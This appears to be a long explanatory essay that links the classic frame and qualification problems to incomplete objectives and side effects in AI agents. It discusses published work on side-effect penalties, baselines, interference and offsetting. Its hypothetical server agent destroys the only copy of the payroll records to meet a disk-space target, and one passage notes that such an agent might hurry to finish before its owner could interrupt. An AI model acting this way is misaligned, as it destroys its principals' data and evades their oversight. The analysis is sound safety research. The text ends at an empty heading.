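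Fodor's question is about relevance, not speed. Murray Shanahan points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem that a search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page, among billions, that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". A system can therefore have all its information within reach without reading through it. But a person chose those two words, and Fodor asks how a system could work out for itself that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

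### Being in a situation

Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, thought the frame problem came from a mistaken picture of intelligence. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recalls that Minsky expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to give a machine common sense. Dreyfus objected that the difficulty lay in knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, not in storing them.

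Minsky's answer was to group facts into "frames" for typical situations, such as a birthday party, so that a program need only consult the facts that normally matter there. But the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. To do that, it has to pick out the features that matter for recognising one, which requires another frame, and so on without end. Gryz illustrates this circularity with a picture in which two dots are eyes. One can see them as eyes only if one already sees the picture as a face.

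Dreyfus, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought that people escape this regress because they are already in a situation when they start to think about it. Someone who learns their way around a city comes to see it differently, rather than building up a store of statements about it. A street corner prompts a turn that it did not prompt before. When a response turns out badly, the person learns to tell apart situations that used to look alike. Likewise, someone leaving a room in the ordinary way just goes out, without noticing a door and recalling what doors are for. On this account, people meet a world already organised by their needs, interests and bodily abilities, so the mind does not have to add relevance to neutral facts.

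Dreyfus was equally critical of machines whose builders shared some of these ideas. Rodney Brooks built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of relying on an internal description that could go out of date. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi treats a block according to its role in the action, not as a particular object with properties. In Dreyfus's view, both "finesse" the frame problem, because their designers had settled in advance everything that could be relevant. Brooks's robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings, and when a block comes near, Pengi follows a rule such as "kick it".

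That criticism seems fair, but Dreyfus's own account describes competence more than it explains it. Shanahan notes that he credits people's "background familiarity" with the world for their ability to work out what is relevant in a new case, without explaining how they do it. Dennett had already complained about philosophers who stop at this point, comparing them to someone who explains a stage trick by observing that the magician only appears to saw the lady in half. Dreyfus put his hopes in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience shapes the patterns of activity that sort possible responses. On this model, relevance comes from learning.

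### The case for keeping the problem small

Patrick Hayes, who had posed the frame problem with McCarthy, thought that the philosophers had changed the subject. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) quotes Fodor's 1987 remark that the problem was "too important to leave it to the hackers", and Hayes's retort that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Hayes had a point about the name, because in the same essay Fodor described the frame problem as "just the problem of nondemonstrative inference". That covers all reasoning short of proof, and nobody could be expected to solve it by improving the situation calculus. Hayes did recognise a larger problem, though, and Dennett borrowed the phrase "the whole pudding" for it from him.

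In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy agreed with most of Dennett's paper. He proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow question and finding another name for the general one, and he liked Drew McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". He also agreed with McDermott that formalising nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow question.

McCarthy's main objection was to Dennett's image of a walking encyclopedia, which knows everything about cliffs and still walks over one. He replied that an encyclopedia cannot even walk, and that knowledge also needs a mechanism that reasons from it to a conclusion about what to do. But he conceded that no such mechanism existed and that the difficulties of building one were poorly understood. The programs that did work relied on facts that people had debugged, and adding a true statement could make them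 start drawing false conclusions. This is close to Dennett's complaint, so on this point they disagreed mostly about what to call the problem.

McDermott defended the narrow reading by arguing that AI had a perfectly good way of avoiding R1D1's predicament, the "sleeping dog" strategy. STRIPS follows this strategy, which relies on most events leaving most things unchanged. A program that uses it never spends time proving that the walls have kept their colour. However, the strategy does not help R1, which failed because it did not update a fact about the bomb that its action had changed.

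McDermott also claimed that solving the frame problem in logic would necessarily take a lot of computation. McCarthy ended his unfinished notes, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), with a reminder to himself to answer this claim. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from peg to peg, one disk at a time. Solving it does not change the colour of any disk. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves, and McCarthy presumably meant that one general proof about moves covers them all, so a program need not check the colours after each one. He did not work out the answer in the notes, but asked himself what was the most ambitious theorem of this kind that anyone could prove.

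Fodor challenged the assumption behind the sleeping dog strategy, that most events leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator on makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon, and switching it off reverses this. If being a fridgeon counts as a fluent, this small action changes a fact about every particle.

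A logician can describe the change in one short formula, so the example is not a problem for the notation. It shows that assuming persistence makes sense only if one starts with the right predicates, and that the assumption itself does not pick them out. McCarthy's example of two chairs, whose positions one can describe in two ways, shows the same thing.

Sperber and Wilson argue that nobody thinks in terms of fridgeons because nothing further follows from the fact that a particle is one. If some food is refrigerated, by contrast, it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have consequences of their own. People favour concepts that support many further conclusions, usually because there is a causal theory behind them. This reasonably explains human habits, but it gives less help to a programmer choosing fluents for an unfamiliar domain, who doesn't yet know which concepts will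 support many conclusions. Gryz argues that the choice comes down to relevance again. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon, but we ignore it because it affects almost nothing we do.

Shanahan's entry partly supports both sides. The technical problem is largely solved. The wider problem of how sentence-like representations could capture open-ended, context-dependent relevance remains difficult for anyone who thinks the mind works by computing over such sentences. Engineers who only want useful programs can ignore it.

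Gryz doubts even the first half of this, and asks where the thinking machines are if the problem that prevented them has been solved. That objection is weak, because the technical problem need not have been the only obstacle. He has better evidence in a puzzle about Reiter's default logic. Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, and people who speak it are normally born in Pennsylvania. Anyone who speaks it also speaks German, and German speakers are normally not born in the United States. Default logic allows either conclusion about where Hermann was born. Any reader can see that his German is irrelevant, since he speaks it only because he speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, but the logic has no way to express that.

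The narrow problem therefore also involves deciding what is relevant, unless a person decides this beforehand, as someone writing successor state axioms does by listing all the causes of change. Lormand calls the assumptions behind that approach "hugely and implausibly bold". Zenon Pylyshyn, who edited the main collections of papers on the dispute, remarked in *The frame problem blues* (1994) that some contributors had divided the problem into parts and then declared that the hard parts were not the real frame problem.

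### What follows if there is no complete list

Neither side claims that anyone could write down everything that might matter to an action. Nobody could act competently if that required such a list, but people make snacks and catch trains every day. Competence therefore cannot consist in consulting a complete list, or in applying rules that would amount to one. Dennett similarly compared the frame problem to discovering that, as far as armchair thought can determine, a trick we have just watched is impossible. Since we have watched it, the mistake must be in our idea of how it is done.

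The argument therefore counts against one design for an intelligent agent and leaves others open. It may also overstate what people achieve. In Sperber and Wilson's example, you have invited Granny to dinner and decide to make osso bucco because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You don't consider years of other evidence about her tastes, including her remark that one can't get good veal any more. They conclude that people never use all the relevant evidence they have. If they are right, Fodor was trying to explain an ability that people lack. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects similarly in his review *So how does the mind work* that Fodor took as his standard what the scientific community has accomplished over millennia, and that common sense accomplishes far less.

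Fodor responded that human limits do not explain how a mind that considers only some of the evidence manages to consider the right part. In Sperber and Wilson's sketch of an answer, the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and remember, which evolution and learning have made likelier than average to be useful. People attend to sudden noises more than to constant ones, and the sight of a snake brings beliefs about snakes to mind. The mind then puts more effort into a line of thought while it is yielding results and less when it stops. Several lines of thought compete, so the mind eventually moves on from any one of them. Sperber and Wilson admit that such a mind would abandon some lines of thought that would have turned out to be very useful. They also rely on memory being organised in useful clusters, for which they have no theory of their own. Their account makes Fodor's problem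 seem smaller but does not fully answer it.

If the difficulty is knowing what is relevant, even a competent agent will sometimes miss things it could have noticed. Dennett thought that people seldom paint themselves into corners partly because they remember stories about fools who did, and partly because they keep checking their progress. He added that they must still know enough to recall the right story at the right time.

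A system that works from a list can seem competent until something happens that its designers did not foresee. Dennett made this criticism of programs based on Minsky's frames and on similar "scripts" for familiar events. They did well when events matched their stereotypes, or departed from them in ways that somebody had anticipated. Otherwise they could not recover, and carried on with a fixed routine, as insects do, until the designer added a provision for the case.

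### Giving an instruction

The readings have different implications for someone instructing another agent. On the narrow reading, the person knows what should stay the same and only needs a way to avoid spelling it out. McCarthy observed in his 1987 notes that people describing the effects of actions to one another do not include large numbers of facts about what stays the same, and he took this as a sign that stating them must be unnecessary. The instructor and the recipient need to share a default, and the instructor then mentions the exceptions. If something goes wrong, a fact was missing, and the remedy is to supply it. McCarthy thought that this required no special expertise, because an informant "need not understand much about how the informee works".

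If Dennett is right, telling the recipient the missing fact may achieve nothing. His robot R1 already knew that the bomb was on the wagon, and would still have pulled the wagon out if an instructor had mentioned it. A long list of further facts would only have given its successor, R1D1, more to deduce from. The instructor relies on the recipient to use the right fact in time, and so needs to know something about how the recipient works. On Fodor's argument, the instructor also cannot say in advance which considerations will bear on the task. Even an instruction to change nothing else depends on what the recipient counts as a change.

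Sperber and Wilson are more hopeful. A person thinking alone has little to go on except how easy a line of thought is and whether it seems productive. But speaking to someone creates an expectation that the words are worth attending to, and the listener can use this to judge roughly how far to pursue their implications. The recipient of an instruction can therefore learn something from the fact that a person chose to give it.

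For Dreyfus, an instruction works because the recipient already lives in much the same world as the person who gives it. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, gives an example that fits this view, though she uses it for her own argument. Someone invited to dinner by a colleague knows to bring a gift, whether the invitation comes in conversation, by email or by post. The gift can be wine, flowers, a dessert or a toy for the colleague's child. The colleague mentions none of this, and the invitation is not short for a list of acceptable gifts, because the colleague has no such list in mind. On Dreyfus's view, a longer invitation would not much help a guest who had never taken part in this kind of life.

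## How do the two problems carry over from describing actions to stating objectives?

Someone who writes an objective for a machine relies on it, often unintentionally, to fill in what the objective leaves unstated, much as a host relies on a dinner guest to work out what to bring. Starting in 2016, a few AI researchers remarked in print that this resembles the old difficulty of describing actions. Their remarks are short, and some claim more than others.

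### The published comparisons

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward, a number computed by a formula the designer wrote. If the formula rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might then short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can expect to find and penalise every such disruption.

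"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to everything else in it. A robot with no motive to break a vase will still break it if the path through the vase is one second shorter and the objective puts no value on the vase. The paper suggests that the designer wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". A footnote adds that this "seems related to the frame problem", without explaining how.

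Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, state the link more firmly. A designer has to specify both what the agent should do and what it should not do. An agent told to remove a computer virus, for example, should not delete files unnecessarily. The frame problem requires someone to specify everything an action does not affect. They write that side effects pose "the same challenge", since the designer would have to specify everything the agent should not affect. The usual remedy they describe is to watch the agent, add a penalty for whatever it did wrong, and try again. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the telephone proof in the same piecemeal way. This method protects only the things somebody has already thought of or seen the agent damage.

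*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen and McIlraith, 2021) makes the broadest comparison. Klassen and McIlraith work on symbolic planning, the tradition that began with STRIPS, and they place incomplete objectives in a series of difficulties that includes the frame and qualification problems. They write that many of these difficulties share the need to fill in, systematically and sensibly, what someone left unstated. For objectives, they call this the "objective interpretation problem", and they treat avoiding side effects as one aspect of it.

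The longer version that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues published in 2022 dropped this comparison from its introduction but explains why planning researchers had mostly overlooked incomplete objectives. People usually design planning domains by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. In the standard program for the missionaries and cannibals problem, for example, each state consists of three numbers, so the program cannot represent damage to anything on the riverbank. Having a person choose a few fluents made the frame problem manageable, but it also hid the gaps in goals. Klassen and colleagues expect these gaps to become visible once programs learn richer descriptions from data.

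### What silence means in an action and in a goal

In a STRIPS action, silence about a fluent means that the fluent keeps its value. Silence in a goal has a different meaning, which is visible in the definitions that Klassen and McIlraith use. A state *s* is the set of fluents that are true. When the conditions of an action *a* hold, the next state is

δ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

where Del(*a*) and Add(*a*) are the action's lists of deletions and additions. A goal *G* is also a set of fluents, and the states that satisfy it are

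*S*_G = {*s* : *G* ⊆ *s*}

The first formula leaves a fluent on neither list unchanged, while the second allows a fluent outside *G* to have any value. If there are 1,000 fluents and the goal mentions one, half of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of values satisfy it, including those in which everything else in the house is broken. The robot's actions limit which of these states it can reach, but the goal does not rank them. STRIPS therefore has a frame assumption for actions but none for goals. Klassen and McIlraith do not draw this contrast, but it follows from their definitions. Amodei and colleagues found the same indifference to unmentioned variables in reward functions.

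A person who hears "move the box to the other side of the room" does not take it as permission to wreck the room. One could try to build this understanding into a planner by having it change the world as little as possible, which Klassen and McIlraith call a conservative stance. STRIPS assumes that the walls will keep their colour, whereas this planner would assume that the owner wants them to, which can be false even if everything it assumes about the walls themselves is true. Krakovna and colleagues mention that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and someone who asks for an omelette wants that change without having to say so.

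For this reason, "the same challenge" seems accurate for the length of the two lists but less so for their contents. A frame axiom is true regardless of who uses it or for what goal. In *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), McCarthy counted this as an advantage of logic: facts can be expressed "independently of purpose", so the same facts serve goals nobody had anticipated. A list of things to protect does depend on purpose. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example of an agent trying to save someone's life, which may knock over a vase on the way but not an inhabited building. The agent has to know what each thing is worth compared with the objective, including things that don't affect its reward.

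The list also depends on whose objections count, whereas a frame axiom needs no reference to a person. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot finishes its plan still holding a screwdriver. That may suit the robot, but it is bad for anyone else in the house who needs the screwdriver.

### Freeing 20 GB on a server

A hypothetical case shows how the three kinds of omission differ. The owner of a small company asks an AI agent with administrator access to "free 20 GB on this server". A 22 GB folder, untouched for three years, contains the only copy of the company's payroll records. Old log and temporary files take up another 23 GB, spread over many folders. The agent could also move some large videos of staff training sessions elsewhere.

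| Possible action | What it leaves unchanged | What it needs in order to work | What the owner would object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old folder | The other files, the user accounts, the company's website | No program has the files open, and no backup on the same disk still holds their contents | Losing the only copy of the payroll records |
| Delete logs and temporary files | The same | The same | Losing the log of a recent break-in that someone is still investigating |
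| Move the videos to a public website | The contents of the videos | A working connection and enough room on the website | Strangers watching the staff |

The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. To plan several deletions in a row, the agent has to conclude that deleting one file leaves the others there, without anyone having to write this out for each pair of files. Successor state axioms or a STRIPS-style update handle this well. If the accounts program reads the old folder at the end of each month, the deletions will also make the next payroll run fail. This indirect effect belongs to the ramification problem, but it is still a fact about the server.

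The qualification problem concerns what an action needs in order to work. On many systems, deleting a file that some program still has open frees no space until that program closes it. An agent that did not know this would delete the files, find the disk as full as before, and have to look for the cause. As with the telephone call, no list of such obstacles would be complete.

Mistakes about either of these matters are mistakes of fact. *ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for having a language model work out the state of the world one action at a time, gives recent examples. Sometimes a model failed to change the state of an object that an action had affected, which the paper relates to the frame problem. Sometimes it updated some of the affected objects but overlooked the indirect effects on others, which the paper relates to the ramification problem. Sometimes it ignored conditions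 stated in the description of the domain, which the paper relates to the qualification problem. The match with the frame problem is loose, since that problem is about what stays the same, but in all three cases there is a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's wishes.

The owner's objection to losing the payroll records is different, because the agent may have correctly predicted that the folder would disappear, that everything else would stay, and that the disk would have 22 GB more room. An objection also need not concern a change to the server. If the agent reads the employees' private mail to decide which messages are unimportant, a complete set of frame axioms would correctly imply that the mail is unchanged, but the employees would still have grounds to complain.

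The three kinds of omission also differ in how they come to light. If files turn out to be open, the disk stays full, which contradicts what the agent believed. Varzinczak's method for revising a description relies on such contradictions. When the payroll records disappear, the agent observes nothing that contradicts its beliefs. The disk has the extra space, so the task has succeeded by the only measure in the request, and the owner discovers the loss at the end of the month.

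### Predicting the broken vase

The main difference is that a better model of the world can supply the missing facts about actions, but does not by itself supply the missing part of an objective. Suppose the agent gives each plan 1 point if at least 20 GB becomes free and subtracts 0.001 for every step. Deleting the old folder takes one step and scores 0.999. Clearing the logs and temporary files takes 40 steps and scores 0.960. An agent with a perfect model of the server correctly predicts that deleting the folder will destroy the payroll records, but deletes it anyway because that loss does not affect the score.

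More accurate beliefs could even make the result worse. An agent that wrongly believed the old folder held only 2 GB would have left it alone and cleared the logs. If it knew the correct size, it would choose the plan that destroys the records.

Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify accidents. In some, the designer gave the system the right objective, and it would have behaved correctly if its beliefs had been perfect. In others, the objective itself was wrong, and pursuing it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They put side effects in the second group. They do not apply the distinction to their footnote about the frame problem, but it shows how that problem differs from side effects. Dennett's robot R1 had a suitable objective, to save its battery, and failed because it did not work out that the bomb would come along on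 the wagon. If it had, it would have looked for another plan. The robot with the box can foresee that it will break the vase and still take the same path, because its objective gives the vase no weight.

One could fairly object that the owner is part of the world too, and what she wants is a fact about it. A good enough model would predict that she will be appalled when she finds the records gone, so it would seem to cover her disapproval along with everything else.

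This is correct as far as knowledge goes, and it means that an agent can learn what the owner wants. But if the agent scores plans by disk space and number of steps, it can predict her dismay accurately without the prediction affecting the score. If she could interrupt the task, the prediction would affect the score, but only by giving the agent a reason to finish before she noticed. The prediction can protect the records only if the agent's objective refers in some way to what she wants. An agent can therefore lack knowledge of the unstated constraint, a reason to act on it, or both, and a better model provides only the knowledge.

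Amodei and colleagues discuss designs that would provide the reason. In one, an agent works with a human towards the human's goals, which the agent has to infer. In another, the agent is uncertain about its reward function and initially assumes that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. With such designs, a better model of people would lead to better behaviour. In 2016, before today's language models, they thought that practical systems were still a long way from a model rich enough to avoid unwanted side effects in general. They also remarked that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, so what matters is people's interests, and change is only a rough guide to them.

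### The bird cage

*Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1985) lists seven uses of nonmonotonic reasoning and separates beliefs about the world from conventions between people. One use is as a rule of conjecture, such as supposing that a tool is in working order. Another is as a convention of communication. In McCarthy's example, if I hire you to build a cage for my bird and you leave off the top, I can refuse to pay, even if you tell the judge that I never said the bird could fly. If you put on a top and I complain of the waste because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with you, since I should have told you that the bird couldn't fly.

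The builder was bound by the customer's requirement even though it was unstated. McCarthy adds that the convention does not depend on most birds being able to fly. If most of the birds that people had cages built for were flightless, the convention would be inefficient, because customers would keep having to mention that their birds could not fly, but it would not be incorrect. Even excellent statistics about pet birds would therefore not improve the builder's defence, because the case depends on what the customer's words commit both parties to.

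He returned to the bird cage in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning in Human Affairs* (1988), about how people reason in ordinary discussion. The example concerns a deal between two people, so applying it to a machine with a delegated objective is an inference. It carries over well to the payroll records. An agent that deleted them could not excuse itself by pointing out that the owner never mentioned them, or that most folders untouched for three years are worthless. The logs are a harder case, because two competent administrators might disagree about whether a request for space covers them. The judge can rule on bird cages because everyone knows the convention. Where no convention exists, knowing how people usually speak will not settle what the request covers.

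### When the person would take the request back

The analogy with the qualification problem is closest in a group of cases that have little to do with side effects. McCarthy's rule about the rowboat was that one can cross in it unless something prevents it. A request has a similar unspoken ending, which is to do this unless something comes up that would make the person withdraw it. The owner of the server might withdraw hers for any of these reasons:

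- A court has ordered the company to preserve all its files.
- The disk is not really full, and the program that reports its use is faulty.
- An intruder has been filling the disk, and the files are evidence.
- The company is replacing the server that evening.

Like the obstacles to using a boat, these reasons have no end, and the owner cannot list the ones that have never occurred to her. Exceptions can also have exceptions. In *A Bird Can Fly*, McCarthy noted that an ostrich might fly if gravity were low enough and the air dense enough. Similarly, the court order might not cover temporary files.

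Two cases in McCarthy's writings come close to this. His 1985 list of uses for nonmonotonic reasoning includes representing a policy, with an example from Jon Doyle, another researcher on such reasoning: "The meeting will be on Wednesday unless another decision is explicitly made". McCarthy points out that probabilities play no part in it. The second case is a Russian folk tale in the notes at the end of *A Bird Can Fly*. A peasant gets a good price for a chicken and buys a sack of peas cheaply, which the listener calls good. The peas leak out through a hole on the way home, which is bad, and then grow into a fine crop beside the path, which is good again, until something eats the crop. McCarthy listed the tale as a problem to formalise and sketched a rule in which a good crop makes the outcome good unless something, such as the crop burning, prevents this. The rule has the same form as his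 rule about flying, but it concerns whether an outcome is good.

Neither case is about requests that a person would withdraw. Klassen and McIlraith place the qualification problem and incomplete objectives in the same series, but they work on side effects. Treating the owner's possible reasons for withdrawing a request as qualifications is an inference, based on the fact that both involve a rule with an open-ended exception.

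An exception to an objective differs from a failed qualification, which keeps an action from having its usual result. The agent can still free 20 GB while violating a court order. Doyle's meeting also moves only if someone explicitly decides to move it, but the owner has made no new decision because she has not yet heard about the court order. The agent has to judge what she would decide if she had.

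To judge that, the agent needs to know why she asked. Suppose one owner wants the space for a database upgrade on Friday and another wants a smaller storage bill, and both write "free 20 GB on this server". If the supplier cancelled the upgrade, the first owner would withdraw her request and the second would not, even if their servers were identical. In the rowboat case, general knowledge connects a leak with a failed crossing, so the reasoner only has to find out whether there is a leak. To connect a cancelled upgrade with a request for disk space, the agent also has to know the purpose of the request.

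The agent has one advantage over McCarthy's reasoner, who can only conjecture that nothing will prevent the crossing. It can ask its owner, who could not have listed her reasons in advance but can usually recognise one when she is shown it. The agent still has to choose what to ask about. Amodei and colleagues describe an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray mobile phones. The robot can usefully ask people whether they have lost anything, but it may not be able to ask often, so it has to treat the phones differently from the wrappers before anyone tells it to.

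## Can "change as little as possible" stand in for unstated constraints?

An agent that can ask questions still has to assume something until the answers arrive. Circumscription fills gaps in descriptions with the assumption that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it. A similar assumption for objectives is that the person wants everything they did not mention left as it was. If that worked, the server's owner would not have to mention the payroll records or the security logs, because an agent that freed the space with the least disturbance would spare both. Researchers have been trying versions of this default since the 1990s.

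### Never disturb, or put back afterwards

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, started from almost the same case. They imagined a software agent that brings disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up, and a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on the highway. They gave a planner two kinds of constraint on a condition *C*:

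- *dont-disturb*(*C*): if *C* holds at the start, it must still hold after every action in the plan.
- *restore*(*C*): if *C* holds at the start, it must hold again after the last action, unless the goal itself contradicts it.

Neither constraint requires the agent to make *C* true. If strangers can already read one of someone's private files, an agent told not to disturb the privacy of those files need not restrict access to it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies all the constraints, so they can never contradict one another.

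The planner checks *dont-disturb* constraints whenever it considers adding an action. If the action threatens a protected condition, the planner has four possible responses:

- It can disavow the threat, if the harmful effect was already true at the start.
- It can confront the threat, if the effect happens only in certain circumstances, by preventing those circumstances.
- It can evade the threat, by arranging for the protected condition to hold in some other way.
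- It can refuse to add the action and look for another.

Suppose the constraint is that every file must either still exist or be on a backup tape, and the planner considers deleting a paper. The paper exists, so the planner can't disavow the threat. Deletion always removes a file, so the planner can't confront the threat either. It can either copy the paper to tape first or refuse to delete it. If the only way to free the space is to destroy files that have no backup, the agent turns down the request.

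The planner handles *restore* constraints only after it has found a way to reach the goal. It then adds clean-up goals, such as recompressing a file that it had to uncompress to search, and drops any that it cannot achieve. Because it doesn't consider tidiness when choosing a method, it may choose one that makes a permanent mess when another would have made none. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated, and they pointed out that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

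Only *dont-disturb* overrides the goal, because Weld and Etzioni reserved it for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. They assumed that a user would rather have an order carried out than have everything tidy. That is sensible for most orders, but somebody has to decide beforehand which constraint each requirement falls under. The payroll records would survive under *dont-disturb*. Under *restore* they might not, since the agent could delete the only copy, fail to recover it, and drop the clean-up goal. Both constraints are concise, and one sentence about backups can protect a million files, but neither constraint protects anything that nobody thought to name.

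### Counting what changed

The definition of a side effect that Klassen and McIlraith use needs no such sentence. Take a STRIPS problem with starting state *I* and goal *G*, and a plan π that ends in the state δ(*I*, π). A fluent *f* gives rise to a side effect if

(*f* ∉ *I*, *f* ∉ *G* and *f* ∈ δ(*I*, π)) or (*f* ∈ *I* and *f* ∉ δ(*I*, π))

A fluent *f* is a side effect if the plan made it true although the goal did not require it, or if the plan made it false. A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with the fewest side effects.

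Which plan changes the least depends heavily on the choice of fluents. Suppose a server has 300 files in its payroll folder and 50,000 logs and temporary files, and the description has one fluent for each file, stating that it exists. Deleting the payroll folder then changes 300 fluents, while clearing enough logs changes tens of thousands, so the plan with the fewest side effects destroys the payroll records. With one fluent per gigabyte, the two plans would change nearly the same number of fluents. McCarthy's two chairs raised the same difficulty for persistence.

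Klassen and McIlraith did not expect the count to separate harmful changes from harmless ones, and they proposed counting something else. In their example, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory, and it leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells on its way.

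| What the planner minimises | Fluents changed as side effects | Animals' goals out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 |
| Changed fluents | 13 | 3 |
| Goals that the animals can no longer reach | Not reported | 1 |

Cleaning any cell lowers the number of changed fluents by the same amount, so a planner that only minimizes that number has no reason to prefer the cells the animals need. The second method gives the planner a reason to prefer them. The truck would have to clean four cells to keep all three goals within reach, so if it can clean only three, it must leave one goal out of reach.

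There are two ways to do this. The truck can let the beaver reach both the tree and the wood while the raccoon is stuck, or let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain. Each leaves one goal out of reach, so they are equally good by the count, although many people would prefer the second because each animal gets something. Klassen and McIlraith allow weights on the goals, which could break the tie. They also define a stricter test of whether the animals can still follow their original plans. The first option is better by that test, because the second makes the raccoon find a new route.

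Minimising changed fluents can even make things worse for others. In another test problem, the ordinary plan changed six fluents and blocked none of the other agents' goals, while the fluent-preserving plan changed only two fluents but blocked one goal.

Counting reachable goals therefore seems closer to what people care about, but somebody has to list the goals. Klassen and McIlraith warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted ones. Their method also considers only what others can do after the robot has finished. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* gives the example of someone who leaves the front door open while out buying groceries and locks it on returning. The final state has no side effect, so the paper suggests also adding up the changes after each step. The choice between the two measures resembles the one between *restore* and *dont-disturb*.

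### Rewarding the agent for what it could still do

Krakovna and colleagues removed the need for the list of goals, at least in small environments. Their reinforcement learning agent has to allow for a second, unknown task in the same environment after the current one. Each possible future task is to reach one of the environment's possible states, and all are equally likely. The agent gets extra reward in proportion to the average of γⁿ over these tasks, where *n* is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's current position and γ is slightly below 1. A task that has become impossible adds nothing, so an agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that involves an intact vase.

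Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible improves on the older idea of rewarding it for being able to return to its starting state. If the task is to make an omelette, the agent can't return to the starting state once it breaks an egg, so it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire. A reward based on future tasks penalizes the fire more than the broken egg, because far more tasks are impossible in a burnt kitchen.

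The extra reward can give the agent an incentive to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, future tasks that involve it are impossible, so the agent can earn more by taking the dish off the belt. They call this an interference incentive. Formally, it exists if an agent with no task could earn more extra reward by departing from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, than by following it.

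Their remedy compares the agent with a baseline, an imaginary twin that has followed the default from the start. The agent now gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the twin could do it too. If the agent needs *n* steps and the twin needs *n*′, the credit is γ to the power of the larger number. The following figures use γ = 0.9 and invented distances.

| Behaviour | Future task | Agent's steps | Twin's steps | Credit without baseline | Credit with baseline |
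|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi | Use the sushi | Impossible | Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the sushi | Use the sushi | 2 | Impossible | 0.81 | 0 |
| Avoids the vase | Use the vase | 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Breaks the vase | Use the vase | Impossible | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With the baseline, the agent gains nothing by taking the sushi, and breaking the vase is penalized as much as before. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the baseline removes incentives to interfere whenever actions have fixed outcomes. The problem is harder when outcomes depend on chance. If a person who may walk into the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should leave the person alone in those cases and protect the vase in the rest. To do that, it would have to know whether the person would have knocked over the vase, and Krakovna and colleagues did not see how to arrange that outside a simulation.

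The baseline is what would happen anyway, which may be bad. Krakovna and colleagues reason that an outcome the agent did not cause is not its side effect. That seems right when the outcome is a customer eating sushi. It is less helpful when the agent's job is to look after something, such as a house whose plants will die if nobody waters them, because doing nothing is then already a failure. Weld and Etzioni considered having an agent prevent harm by others, and expected users to find this "extremely annoying".

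### The open door

Even if the default is to do nothing, the designer still has to choose when the twin starts doing nothing. It could start at the beginning of the task, or from the state the agent was in one step ago. The second version, called stepwise, was common when Krakovna and colleagues wrote, and they showed how it fails.

Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. The stepwise version can penalise the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, if the method looks ahead to delayed effects. But once the door is open, the vase also breaks for a twin that does nothing from then on, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and leaves it open. If the twin has instead done nothing since the start, its door is still shut and its vase intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

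Starting the twin at the beginning causes a different problem. Suppose the vase is on the conveyor belt, about to fall off, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The twin does nothing, so the vase breaks in its world. After collecting the reward, the agent can match that world by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but one the owner wants.

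They distinguish the cases by whether the undone effect was part of the objective. Saving the vase was the point of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the store. They suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, not for removing it from the belt. The baseline therefore works only if the designer states fully what the task should achieve, though that is easier than listing everything the task should not damage.

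### Results in small grids

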